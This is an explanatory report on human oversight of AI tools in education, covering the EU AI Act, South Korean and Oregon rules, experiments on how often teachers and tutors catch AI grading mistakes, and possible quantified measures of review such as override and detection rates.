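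Annex III to the act lists four high-risk uses in education: admission or assignment to institutions, evaluation of learning outcomes, assessment of the level of education a person should receive, and detection of prohibited behaviour during tests. In *Governing AI in Education*, Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues read the list as including automated grading and exam proctoring. The maths placement tool would probably qualify too, since it helps decide which level a student can reach. Software that scans students' messages outside tests is harder to fit into the four categories, even though its alerts can bring the police to a child's home.

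Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it operates
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

A separate article requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Most of these requirements concern what the overseer is able to do. Even if a vendor provides clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, the counsellor might never override anything.

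The duties for these education uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027, so no EU school has to follow Article 14 yet.

Article 14(5) contains one of the few numerical requirements for human review in these laws. It covers remote biometric identification, for example when software compares the faces in camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Some police, migration, border and asylum uses are exempt. The act also requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the result. This is almost a quantified oversight rule, because an inspector can count the names logged for each match, though the log might not prove that the two people worked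 separately.

The rule doesn't apply to grading, because essay-scoring software doesn't identify anyone from biometric data. It also doesn't cover software that only checks whether a student logging in to an exam is who she claims to be. A school would have to follow the rule only if it used something like facial recognition to pick out a banned visitor in a crowd.

Requiring two people to confirm a face match is probably easier than requiring two to confirm a grade. The match is right or wrong, a mistake could lead to an arrest, and a system that works properly should produce few matches that need action. Two teachers may honestly disagree about an essay, and requiring two reviewers for each of 1,000 placements would double a district's review work. But the idea could still apply to rare, serious outputs. In Baltimore County, for example, the district's safety staff acted as a second check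 when they cancelled an alert that the vendor's staff had passed on.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, treats the evaluation of students in early childhood, primary and secondary education as a "high-impact" use of AI. Companies that provide such systems must arrange for human management and supervision and keep documents on the measures they take. The act doesn't specify a share of evaluations that a person must review.

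### When a sample is enough

Oregon is less strict about routine work. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a June 16 form that is part of the state's AI policy, calls for a responsible person to confirm that an output is correct and appropriate before its release. It adds that sampling "may constitute sufficient human review" for repetitive processes, such as using AI to turn scanned pages into text.

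Oregon's sentence about sampling does not necessarily conflict with the ICO's view of spot checks, because the two concern different kinds of work. Oregon's example is a low-risk, internal use that does not affect anyone's rights, while the ICO's draft concerns significant decisions about people. For higher-risk uses, Oregon requires a more detailed account of the risks and of the human review, with concrete safeguards.

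Some school cases will fall in between. Suppose the invented district scans 1,000 handwritten teacher recommendations and feeds the text into its placement tool. Reading the handwriting is a repetitive process, so the district could check a sample of 50 forms to estimate how often the software misreads them. But a misread "not ready for algebra" could put a student in the wrong course, so the counsellor would still need to look at the original form when she reviews a placement. Oregon's form doesn't specify a sample size or the error rate at which sampling is no longer acceptable.

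It also requires little record-keeping. Agencies keep a review log only if they consider one appropriate, and for many uses signing a document or closing a ticket is enough. One question on the form is whether the reviewer could honestly say, "If this is wrong, it's on me". This may make her more careful, but an inspector can't check what she was willing to take responsibility for.

### What documents can prove

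The tests in the UK, the Netherlands and California overlap considerably, and an inspector could check much of what they require without meeting the reviewer. The table applies this to the counsellor in the maths placement example.

| What the tests require | Evidence in documents | What an inspector would have to observe or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the output | Job description, written procedure, software permissions | Whether managers discourage overrides |
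| Training | Course records and test results | Whether she can explain a recommendation and its weaknesses |
| Review before the decision takes effect | Time stamps for the review and the placement | Very little, if the time stamps are reliable |
| Attention to other relevant information | A log of the files she opened | Whether she read them |
| Actual analysis | Written reasons for each placement | Whether the reasons led to the decision or she added them afterwards |

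Records can more easily show that someone didn't analyse a case than that they did. If a log shows that a counsellor approved a placement four seconds after opening an eight-page file, she can't have read the file, but if she took ten minutes, she may have studied it or been doing something else. Written reasons help, but a counsellor can write "consistent with previous grades" 1,000 times, and software can now produce a more convincing note in seconds.

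An inspector could learn more by sitting beside the counsellor while she worked through ten files and asking her to explain each choice. But this wouldn't show how she works on an ordinary afternoon, when she has 200 files waiting and nobody is watching. A counsellor who read every file carefully could still overlook a bad recommendation, and she would pass all of these tests because none of them sets the share of bad recommendations she must catch.

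## How often do people catch an AI tool's mistakes?

Researchers can count the mistakes a reviewer corrects only if they know the right answers in advance, so they often plant the mistakes themselves. A few experiments since 2025 have done this with teachers or tutors. The reviewers corrected some of the mistakes but left many in place, and in one experiment they also changed so many correct answers to wrong ones that the AI tool would have been more accurate without them.

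### How far teachers moved a wrong mark

In by far the largest of these experiments, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. About half of the teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. The rest saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. A list beside the work showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers had to do little more than count the correct ones.

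The suggested mark was three points off. When it was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from AI, and 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague. In both cases, they had removed roughly half of the error. The published result is that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, after an adjustment for differences between the teachers that raised the effect from 0.20 to 0.30 points. Without the adjustment, the difference is about 14%.

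When the suggested mark was too lenient, the remaining gap was 1.81 points if the mark was labelled as the AI's and 1.93 if it was labelled as a colleague's, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both gaps are larger than those for harsh marks, so the teachers corrected harsh marks more fully than lenient ones.

The AI label accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. Teachers who corrected a colleague's harsh mark were still 1.38 points off, even though the list in front of them revealed the answer. The 5 may have pulled their marks towards the middle, or they may have thought the work deserved something other than a count of correct answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group marked the work without a suggestion. No group saw a correct suggestion either, so nobody knows how often the same teachers would have changed a correct mark to a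 wrong one.

The averages also don't show how many teachers caught the mistake. A remaining gap of 1.58 points could result from every teacher moving the mark about halfway, which would be a detection rate of zero, or from 47% correcting it fully and the rest leaving it alone.

The teachers deferred to the AI label even though they were, on average, reluctant to let AI grade, rating their willingness at −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust hadn't made them more vigilant. Her team thinks a harsh mark made the AI seem competent, but the evidence for this is mixed. The analysis links the AI label to higher perceived competence, yet the teachers rated human graders as more able in both scenarios. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been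 justifying those marks.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot in which about 20 volunteer teachers around Puget Sound, in the US state of Washington, tried an AI grading platform. They didn't treat its output as final, which is encouraging, but teachers with this attitude could still catch few of its mistakes, so there is reason not to rely on what reviewers say about their own caution.

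### What happens to correct suggestions

A reviewer who distrusted every suggestion would catch many mistakes but also spoil many good answers. An experiment has to mix right and wrong suggestions to measure both effects, as Chen, Li and colleagues did in *AI Knows Best?* (2025). They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by recognising effort instead of just saying "good job". This task is similar to marking and has a yes-or-no answer. The participants judged 20 responses without help, and 20 in each of several versions of the task with help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was wrong about four in every 20.

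| Reviewer and help given | Right when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 48% | 25% | 70% |
| Tutors, AI answer | 34% | 21% | 70% |
| Tutors, AI answer and written reasoning | 25% | 16% | 73% |
| Online recruits, no AI | 46% | 22% | 71% |
| Online recruits, AI answer | 25% | 13% | 74% |
| Online recruits, AI answer and written reasoning | 20% | 12% | 75% |

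When the tutors saw only the AI's answer, they corrected 34% of its mistakes. They had got 48% of the same kind of item right without AI, so the wrong answers misled them on roughly one item in seven. This is automation bias, although the tutors would have made most of their errors on these items without AI, because the items were hard for them.

The tutors did more damage by rejecting good advice. Suppose they reviewed 1,000 AI answers at the rates in the table. The AI would get 200 wrong, and the tutors would correct 68 of those. But they would also change about 165 of the 800 correct answers to wrong ones (false overrides). The review would raise the number of wrong decisions from 200 to about 297.

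The invented district may still need a person to check its placement tool. The tutors were right 70% of the time without AI, while the AI they were correcting was right 80% of the time. A counsellor who knows her students, however, may be better at placement than the tool. The district would have to test whether she is, because neither her job title nor the vendor's accuracy figure shows that.

Some of the judgements counted as mistakes, both the AI's and the tutors', were probably arguable. The reference judgement came from two experienced tutors who agreed substantially but not completely, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements.

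### Experience

The Greek teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, and the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with experience. The effect looked larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the margins of error for some groups overlap.

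The tutors had an average age of 22, though Chen and colleagues call them experienced. They caught more of the AI's mistakes than the online recruits did, but they also overrode more of its correct answers and were slightly less accurate overall.

Experience made a bigger difference in an older experiment on radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 46% of the time.

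The Greek result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because reading a mammogram takes skill that grows with practice, while anyone could count the correct answers on the Greek list. Experience probably helps more when the mistake is hard to see and the reviewer has often made the same judgement without the tool. Maths placement may be such a case, but years spent in a school office would be a poor measure of the relevant experience.

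### Explanations and confidence scores

In the tutoring experiment, seeing the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Tutors who saw the reasoning corrected 25% of the mistakes, compared with 34% without it. Highlighting the relevant words in the response had no clear effect.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on more than one kind of data, produced a similar but weaker pattern. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In both experiments, explanations did more to persuade people to accept the advice than to help them check it.

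The format of an AI tool's explanations may affect how well people catch its mistakes. Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, built an AI grader for primary school maths that gives a short reason for each marking step and labels its confidence in each mark as high or low. They then studied how 14 teachers used it. Step-by-step explanations had a positive likelihood ratio of 11.5, compared with 4.60 for a single summary. This ratio divides how often a signal appears when it should by how often it appears when it shouldn't, so a higher figure means the signal separates the cases better. The result is promising, but 14 teachers is a very small sample, and two of the three authors work for an education technology company.

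Confidence labels would let a school send only the doubtful marks to a teacher, which could save a lot of time, but she would never see the mistakes the tool made with high confidence. Uma and colleagues cite earlier research in which 22% of an AI grader's mistakes were of this kind. Even if the teacher caught half of the other 78%, the school would correct only 39% of all the mistakes.

*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* is a registered experiment in which school teachers are to grade short examples with no AI suggestion, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade and a brief rationale. Some of the suggestions will be deliberately wrong. The results could show how teachers grade the same work on their own, how many AI mistakes they catch, and how many correct AI grades they wrongly change.

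### Marking first

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, which they call anchoring bias. An obvious remedy is to hide the AI's suggestion until the reviewer has marked the work herself, but this means she still has to do the marking.

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a university lecturer marked 35 handwritten exam papers without seeing the AI's marks, then compared the two sets and rechecked every question where they differed by at least half a mark. The lecturer raised eight marks to match the AI's and left one unchanged because the AI's mark was too generous. The lecturer also changed three marks on one drawing for reasons unrelated to the AI.

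Those eight changes could be corrections of human mistakes, since a tired marker can easily overlook partial credit. They could also be anchoring, with the tool's marks swaying the lecturer after the first marking instead of during it. A third person who re-marked the disputed answers without seeing either mark could have settled the question. With one lecturer and no comparison group, the exercise can't show that marking first raises the detection rate.

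The comparison does have a practical advantage, because it keeps the lecturer's original marks. If a district records a reviewer's first view as well as the final decision, it can see whether she already agreed with the AI or changed her mind to match it. The comparison still misses answers where both marks were wrong in the same way, because the lecturer had no reason to look at them again.

### When a person and a tool do better together

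The best overview, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments. It found that on average people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Some combinations did outperform both. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the combination was right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%).

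People were better than the AI at recognising birds, so they were well placed to decide when to rely on it. They were barely better than a coin toss at spotting fake reviews and had little basis for overruling a tool that did much better. The tutors judging praise were in a similar but less extreme position. For a school, this suggests checking how well reviewers do without the tool before asking them to correct it.

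AI can also help people do work that has no single right answer. In a randomised trial in a large economics course, teaching assistants commented on students' essays using FeedbackWriter, a tool that suggested comments they could keep, edit or discard. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports that students who received this feedback revised their essays better than those who received feedback from people alone. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) reports that the trial had 354 students and compares the gain to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The tool ties each comment to one item of the marking scheme and highlights the sentences it is based on, which probably makes a bad suggestion easier to spot.

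The trial is good evidence for giving assistants AI help, but weaker evidence that they are good at catching its mistakes. It compared AI-assisted feedback with human-only feedback, so it can't show what would have happened if the AI's comments had gone straight to students. The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements on the marking scheme and changed 12%. Michigan Engineering presents this as a sign of how important human oversight is, but the 12% only measures how often the assistants overrode the AI. Their changes may have corrected mistakes, introduced them, or both.

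Override rates can also vary greatly between settings. In a small university pilot of an AI grader for programming exercises, *PyEvalAI* (2025), tutors gave the same mark as the AI to 182 of 277 solutions (65.7%) and a different mark to the other 34.3%. That is almost three times the teaching assistants' rate, but the tutors weren't necessarily more vigilant. The AI may have been worse at the task, or the tutors may have disagreed among themselves just as often, which the pilot didn't measure.

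### Green's objection, and later work

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials be free to override its output, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. School rules now use all three approaches or similar ones.

Green argued that such policies assign people a role they can't perform. An official has to judge how far to trust each output, follow the good ones and override the bad ones. The evidence Green reviewed suggested that people are poor at this, and that their overrides often make decisions less accurate. He concluded from this that a policy can make a faulty tool look acceptable without delivering real oversight, because somebody appears to be in charge of the tool. He recommended that agencies justify both the tool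 and the proposed oversight before using either.

The newer experiments support much of this. The tutors who turned 165 correct answers in 1,000 into wrong ones resemble the official Green describes. But "can't perform" is too strong if it means that review achieves nothing. Greek teachers removed about half of a three-point error, which matters to a student, and people improved on the AI at classifying birds. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that nobody should assume a reviewer improves decisions until someone has measured it for that task and that tool.

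Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They cite Green's point that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. But they think an organisation can design oversight to be effective and evaluate whether it is. They say catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. They would judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, so they would consider a reviewer who approves every output ineffective unless the outputs were already harmless.

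Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that long use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight requires, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. If this applies to schools, a counsellor who has made placements by hand for ten years may be a good reviewer in the tool's first year but a worse one by its fifth. Her successor may never have placed a student without the tool. Mitchell and colleagues write about AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, so their argument may apply less to a tool that makes one recommendation per student. They suggest remedies such as rotating staff and giving them practice in the underlying work, but their position paper doesn't test these remedies.

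### Time, workload and the power to refuse

Extra review time doesn't always produce better review. In the tutoring experiment, tutors spent about six seconds on an item when they saw only the AI's answer. When they also saw its reasoning, they spent about ten seconds but caught fewer mistakes. They presumably spent the extra time reading the AI's argument rather than looking for reasons to reject it. A counsellor with ten minutes per placement could spend them reading the student's file or the tool's justification, and either would satisfy a minimum review time.

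None of these experiments varied time pressure by itself, though too little time must eventually reduce how many mistakes people catch. Chen and colleagues note that their participants may have tried harder than a busy teacher would late at night. Respondents to the Greek survey had no pile of marking waiting either. Detection rates in schools could therefore be lower, although Dolan points out that less clear-cut work might prompt teachers to think more independently.

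The kind of work reviewers are given matters, as well as the amount. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve things repeatedly stop paying attention to them. A stream of false alarms may have a similar effect. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two-thirds of their Gaggle alerts to be non-issues. That was about 800 alerts in ten months, and somebody had to examine each one in case it concerned a suicidal student. To find out how many real dangers the officials dismissed by mistake, someone would have to review the dismissed alerts a second time, independently.

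If 2% of a placement tool's recommendations are wrong, a counsellor checking them will see 49 good ones for every bad one, and may go a whole afternoon without finding anything to correct. The AI in the tutoring experiment was wrong ten times as often, so its mistakes were much less surprising. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rarely need to intervene may also lose the ability to engage when they need to. It would be optimistic to assume that a detection rate measured with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time would hold for one that is wrong 2% of the time.

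Training could plausibly help people catch more mistakes, but there is little direct evidence for this so far. Everyone in the tutoring experiment completed a module on effective praise before starting, and the tutors still corrected only a third of the AI's mistakes. However, the module taught the task rather than how the tool tends to fail. Megalokonomou told Dolan that she is developing a programme to help teachers recognise when their own judgement is likely to be wrong. An experiment could give the same set of planted mistakes to teachers who have and haven't completed the programme, and compare how many each group catches.

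A reviewer needs independence to notice a mistake, for example by forming her own view first, and the power to refuse the tool's decision when she finds one. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that intervention requires both understanding and enough control to act on it. An office clerk who spots a bad placement but has to persuade a vendor to change it understands the problem but lacks that control.

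The false gun alert in Baltimore County shows why a reviewer's power must extend to other people's actions. Safety staff quickly cancelled the alert, which would count as a caught mistake if reviewers were scored, but police still confronted the student because the principal had missed the cancellation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* cites the misidentification as an example of inaccurate threat detection and recommends that states prohibit or strictly limit tools that label objects as weapons.

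More accurate software would have prevented this alarm. But even with the existing software, the safety staff's correct judgement would have protected the student if cancelling an alert had locked it for everyone. A district that measures its detection rate should therefore count a mistake as corrected only if the correction takes effect.

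## What could a rule count, and what does each measure miss?

A quantified oversight rule could count a counsellor's work, such as how many files she opens and how long she spends on them, or it could count how many decisions turn out right and wrong. Counting the work takes much less effort because software can log most of it automatically, but a counsellor can open every file, write a reason for every placement and still miss most of the bad recommendations. Counting results usually requires a reference judgement to compare the decisions against.

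### Counting the work

The invented district could use its approval log to calculate coverage, the share of the tool's outputs recorded as reviewed by a person. Coverage would be 100% even if a counsellor approved all 1,000 recommendations without reading them.

A district can also raise its coverage by narrowing what counts as an output. Staff who review all 60 flags from the dropout tool in the earlier example have covered 100% of the flags but only 12% of the 500 students.

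If a rule doesn't require people to review every case, it matters which ones they review. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that people normally review a sample after the decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened. It suggests checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the tool's confidence is low. Reviewers would probably find more errors per hour this way, but the district could no longer treat the error rate in those files as the rate for all 1,000.

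SlashGear's *What Is The 30% Rule For AI* describes the popular "30% rule" as a division of labour in which AI handles 70% of a workflow and people do the 30% that needs creativity and critical thinking. The rule's origins are hard to trace. It limits AI's share of the work but isn't a coverage target, so it doesn't measure oversight. A district would comply even if a counsellor placed 300 students by hand and the tool placed the other 700 unchecked.

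A rule could instead set a number of minutes per case, which software can measure from when the reviewer opens a file until she decides. An average is particularly easy to manipulate. Suppose the rule requires an average of five minutes and a counsellor reviews 1,000 placements, for a total of 5,000 minutes. She could approve 900 placements in ten seconds each and leave the other 100 files open for about 48 minutes each while she did something else. A minimum for every case would prevent this, but she could still leave each file open for the required time without reading it.

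The number of minutes is also hard to choose. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photo shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weak spots or concentrating on borderline answers. The workshops collected opinions and designs for better software, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors. But a rule that required reviewers to check everything without giving them enough time would push them into the approach that participants disliked.

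The number of cases per reviewer per day is the number of decisions divided by the total days reviewers spent on them. A cap of 50 would spread the 1,000 placements over 20 days and leave about seven minutes for each file in a six-hour day. If the counsellor also spends four of those hours meeting students, she has less than two and a half minutes per file, so a cap means little unless it also accounts for her other duties. A district could evade the cap by authorising four more reviewers and letting one person enter all the decisions under their names.

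A cap on cases per day also doesn't prevent pressure from managers. The EDPS describes employment advisers in Poland who were supposed to supervise an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. The advisers had too much work, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A cap would have solved only the workload problem.

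Finally, a rule could require the reviewer to record her own choice before she sees the tool's. The software would store her first choice, the time it revealed the recommendation, and her final choice. The district could then report the share of cases in which she chose first and how often she switched to the tool's answer. The EDPS suggests having reviewers decide first when a task is not urgent, which would include maths placement but not a weapons alert.

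A counsellor in a hurry could enter "standard course" for all 1,000 students and then accept whatever the tool recommended. An auditor would notice 1,000 identical entries, but would find it harder to notice if she had instead copied each student's level from the previous year.

### Two districts with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes. The approval log already contains it, and a rate of zero can look like rubber-stamping, but the rate depends on the tool as well as the reviewer. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises the question of whether the officers were exercising their own judgement.

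A figure like this can't settle the question, as two invented districts show. Each has 1,000 maths placements and a counsellor who reviews all of them. In District A, the tool makes 50 wrong recommendations. The counsellor corrects 45 of them and changes five correct recommendations to wrong ones. In District B, the tool makes 200 wrong recommendations. The counsellor corrects 30 of them and changes 20 correct recommendations to wrong ones.

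Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the false override rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Then:

- override rate = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*
- remaining error = *e*·(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The override rate counts both the errors that the reviewer corrects, *e·d*, and the correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones, (1 − *e*)·*f*. It therefore rises whether her changes make decisions better or worse.

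| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (*e*) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Errors corrected (*d*) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| False overrides (*f*) | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| Override rate | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Remaining error | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |

An inspector with only the approval logs would see 50 overrides in each district, but District B has 19 times as many students in the wrong course.

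The override formula assumes that changing a wrong recommendation always makes it right. This is true if there are only two courses. With three, the counsellor could move a student from one wrong course to another, which would add to the override rate without reducing the remaining error.

A district that had to reach a minimum override rate of 5% could do so by changing 50 recommendations at random. With District A's tool, 47 or 48 of those changes would make a correct placement wrong. The number of wrong placements would rise from 50 to about 95, so students would be better off with no review.

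### Counting the results

The detection rate is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overrides. To calculate them, a district needs cases in which it knows whether the tool was right. Together, the two rates measure what the reviewer adds, which counts of clicks or minutes cannot do.

Either rate is easy to meet on its own, because a counsellor can get a false override rate of zero by never changing anything, or a very high detection rate by changing nearly everything. A district could also test her only on absurd mistakes, such as recommending calculus for a student who is failing arithmetic, and report that she caught them all.

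There is a realistic risk that overseers will object too often. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount an AI system's outputs too heavily. They think the EU's AI Act may even give providers an incentive to encourage this, because the Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, and its aim of reducing risk fits better with overcorrection than with undercorrection. In a school, however, overturning a correct placement can harm a student as much as missing an error.

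Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *e·d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*. The detection rate must be more than four times the false override rate if the tool is wrong 20% of the time, more than 19 times if it is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 49 times if it is wrong 2% of the time. As the tool improves, a reviewer must therefore be more careful not to change correct outputs. District B's counsellor has a detection rate six times her false override rate, so she helps a little. The tutors who checked GPT-4's judgements of praise made the results worse because their ratio was less than two.

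Remaining error is the number of decisions that are still wrong after review, divided by all decisions. A district can estimate it by comparing a random sample of finished placements with reference judgements. This is probably the measure that matters most to students, who don't care whether the tool or the counsellor put them in the wrong course. But it is a poor test of human review, because a district with a tool that is wrong only 1% of the time and a counsellor who approves everything unread will have the same remaining error as District A. A district could also lower the figure by counting any course that the two reference teachers consider "acceptable" as correct.

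Subtracting the error that remains after review from the tool's error measures the reviewer's contribution. District A's counsellor removed 40 wrong placements per 1,000, and District B's removed ten. This difference shouldn't be a target either, because the easiest way to increase it is to buy a worse tool, which gives the counsellor more mistakes to correct.

Averages can also hide which students the errors affect. The ten students in the wrong course in District A could all be English learners. The EDPS describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,400 professionals would override biased recommendations in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. A district could calculate every rate separately for each group of students, but it would still have to decide what counts as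 fair. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* that fairness has several definitions and that a system can't satisfy all of them at once.

Successful appeals are the only result a district can count without making its own reference judgements. It could report them per 1,000 decisions or as a share of all appeals. The count misses every error that no family challenges. Suppose District A explains the appeals process clearly, and eight of its ten students in the wrong course appeal and win. District B mentions appeals only on page 40 of its handbook, and six of its 190 misplaced students appeal and win. District A has more successful appeals despite making far fewer errors. A district that had to keep the number down could set a short deadline or reject more appeals.

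### Ability and readiness to object

District B's superintendent might conclude that the counsellor needs to object more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, can show whether this would help. It measures separately how well a person can tell two situations apart and how much evidence she wants before she responds. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, observed accuracy depends on both, and simple accuracy measures often mix the two together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

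For a reviewer, an objection to a wrong output is a "hit" and an objection to a correct one is a "false alarm". With two courses, the hit rate *H* is simply her detection rate and the false alarm rate *F* is her false override rate. The theory turns them into two new numbers:

- sensitivity: *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½·[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is different from the detection rate *d*. A reviewer with a *d′* of 0 can't tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. A reviewer with a higher criterion wants stronger evidence before she objects.

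District A's counsellor has a *d′* of about 3.8 and a *c* of about 0.6. District B's counsellor has a *d′* of about 0.9 and a *c* of about 1.5. Her higher *c* means she is more reluctant to object, as the superintendent suspected, but her lower *d′* means she is also much worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

Suppose the superintendent orders her to catch half of the tool's mistakes, and she complies by objecting on weaker evidence. If her sensitivity stays the same and the theory's usual bell curves apply, her false override rate will rise from 2.5% to about 18%. She will correct 100 wrong recommendations but wrongly override about 142 correct ones. That leaves 242 students in the wrong course, compared with 200 if nobody had reviewed anything. If both kinds of error are equally bad, her original criterion, which left 190 students in the wrong course, was already almost ideal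 for someone with her ability. She could reduce that number substantially only by getting better at recognising the tool's mistakes.

One kind of error may be worse than the other. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best criterion depends on how good or bad each outcome is. A district that cares most about not holding back capable students might want its counsellor to object more readily when the tool recommends the lower course, even if this puts more students in a course that is too hard.

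Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task. They say that overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, which suggests how the counsellor could improve. The district might find that she can't see last year's teacher comments, that the software puts them behind three menus, or that she reads "works slowly" as a sign of low ability. Each problem needs a different solution, and ordering her to override more often wouldn't solve any of them.

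Researchers have also used the theory to find effects that accuracy figures miss. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words. Some worked without AI. Others saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with extra information. A further group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

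Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their criterion for saying so was lower than that of people without AI, by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation, but the extra time made no clear difference to accuracy.

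If counsellors react in the same way when they judge whether a student is ready for advanced maths, a tool could lead them to place more students in courses that are too hard and fewer in courses that are too easy, without changing the total number of errors. A district that tracked only the total would miss this change, so it should count the two kinds of error separately.

The experiment is weaker evidence about oversight itself, because its criterion measures how readily people said "yes, the theme is there", not how readily they objected to the AI. Some of the shift may also have been sensible. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* explains that a person who gets a warning from a reasonably good system should need less further evidence to agree with it. The participants were laypeople with differing knowledge of this kind of puzzle, although Benk and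 Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. They list expert populations as a subject for future research.

### The Dagstuhl framework

Gaube and colleagues (2026) describe three ways oversight can reduce harm, from least to most demanding. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, for example when a student arrives from abroad with records that the placement tool can't read. In error detection, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, a person relies on the AI when it works well and intervenes when it doesn't, and at best the two together do better than either would alone.

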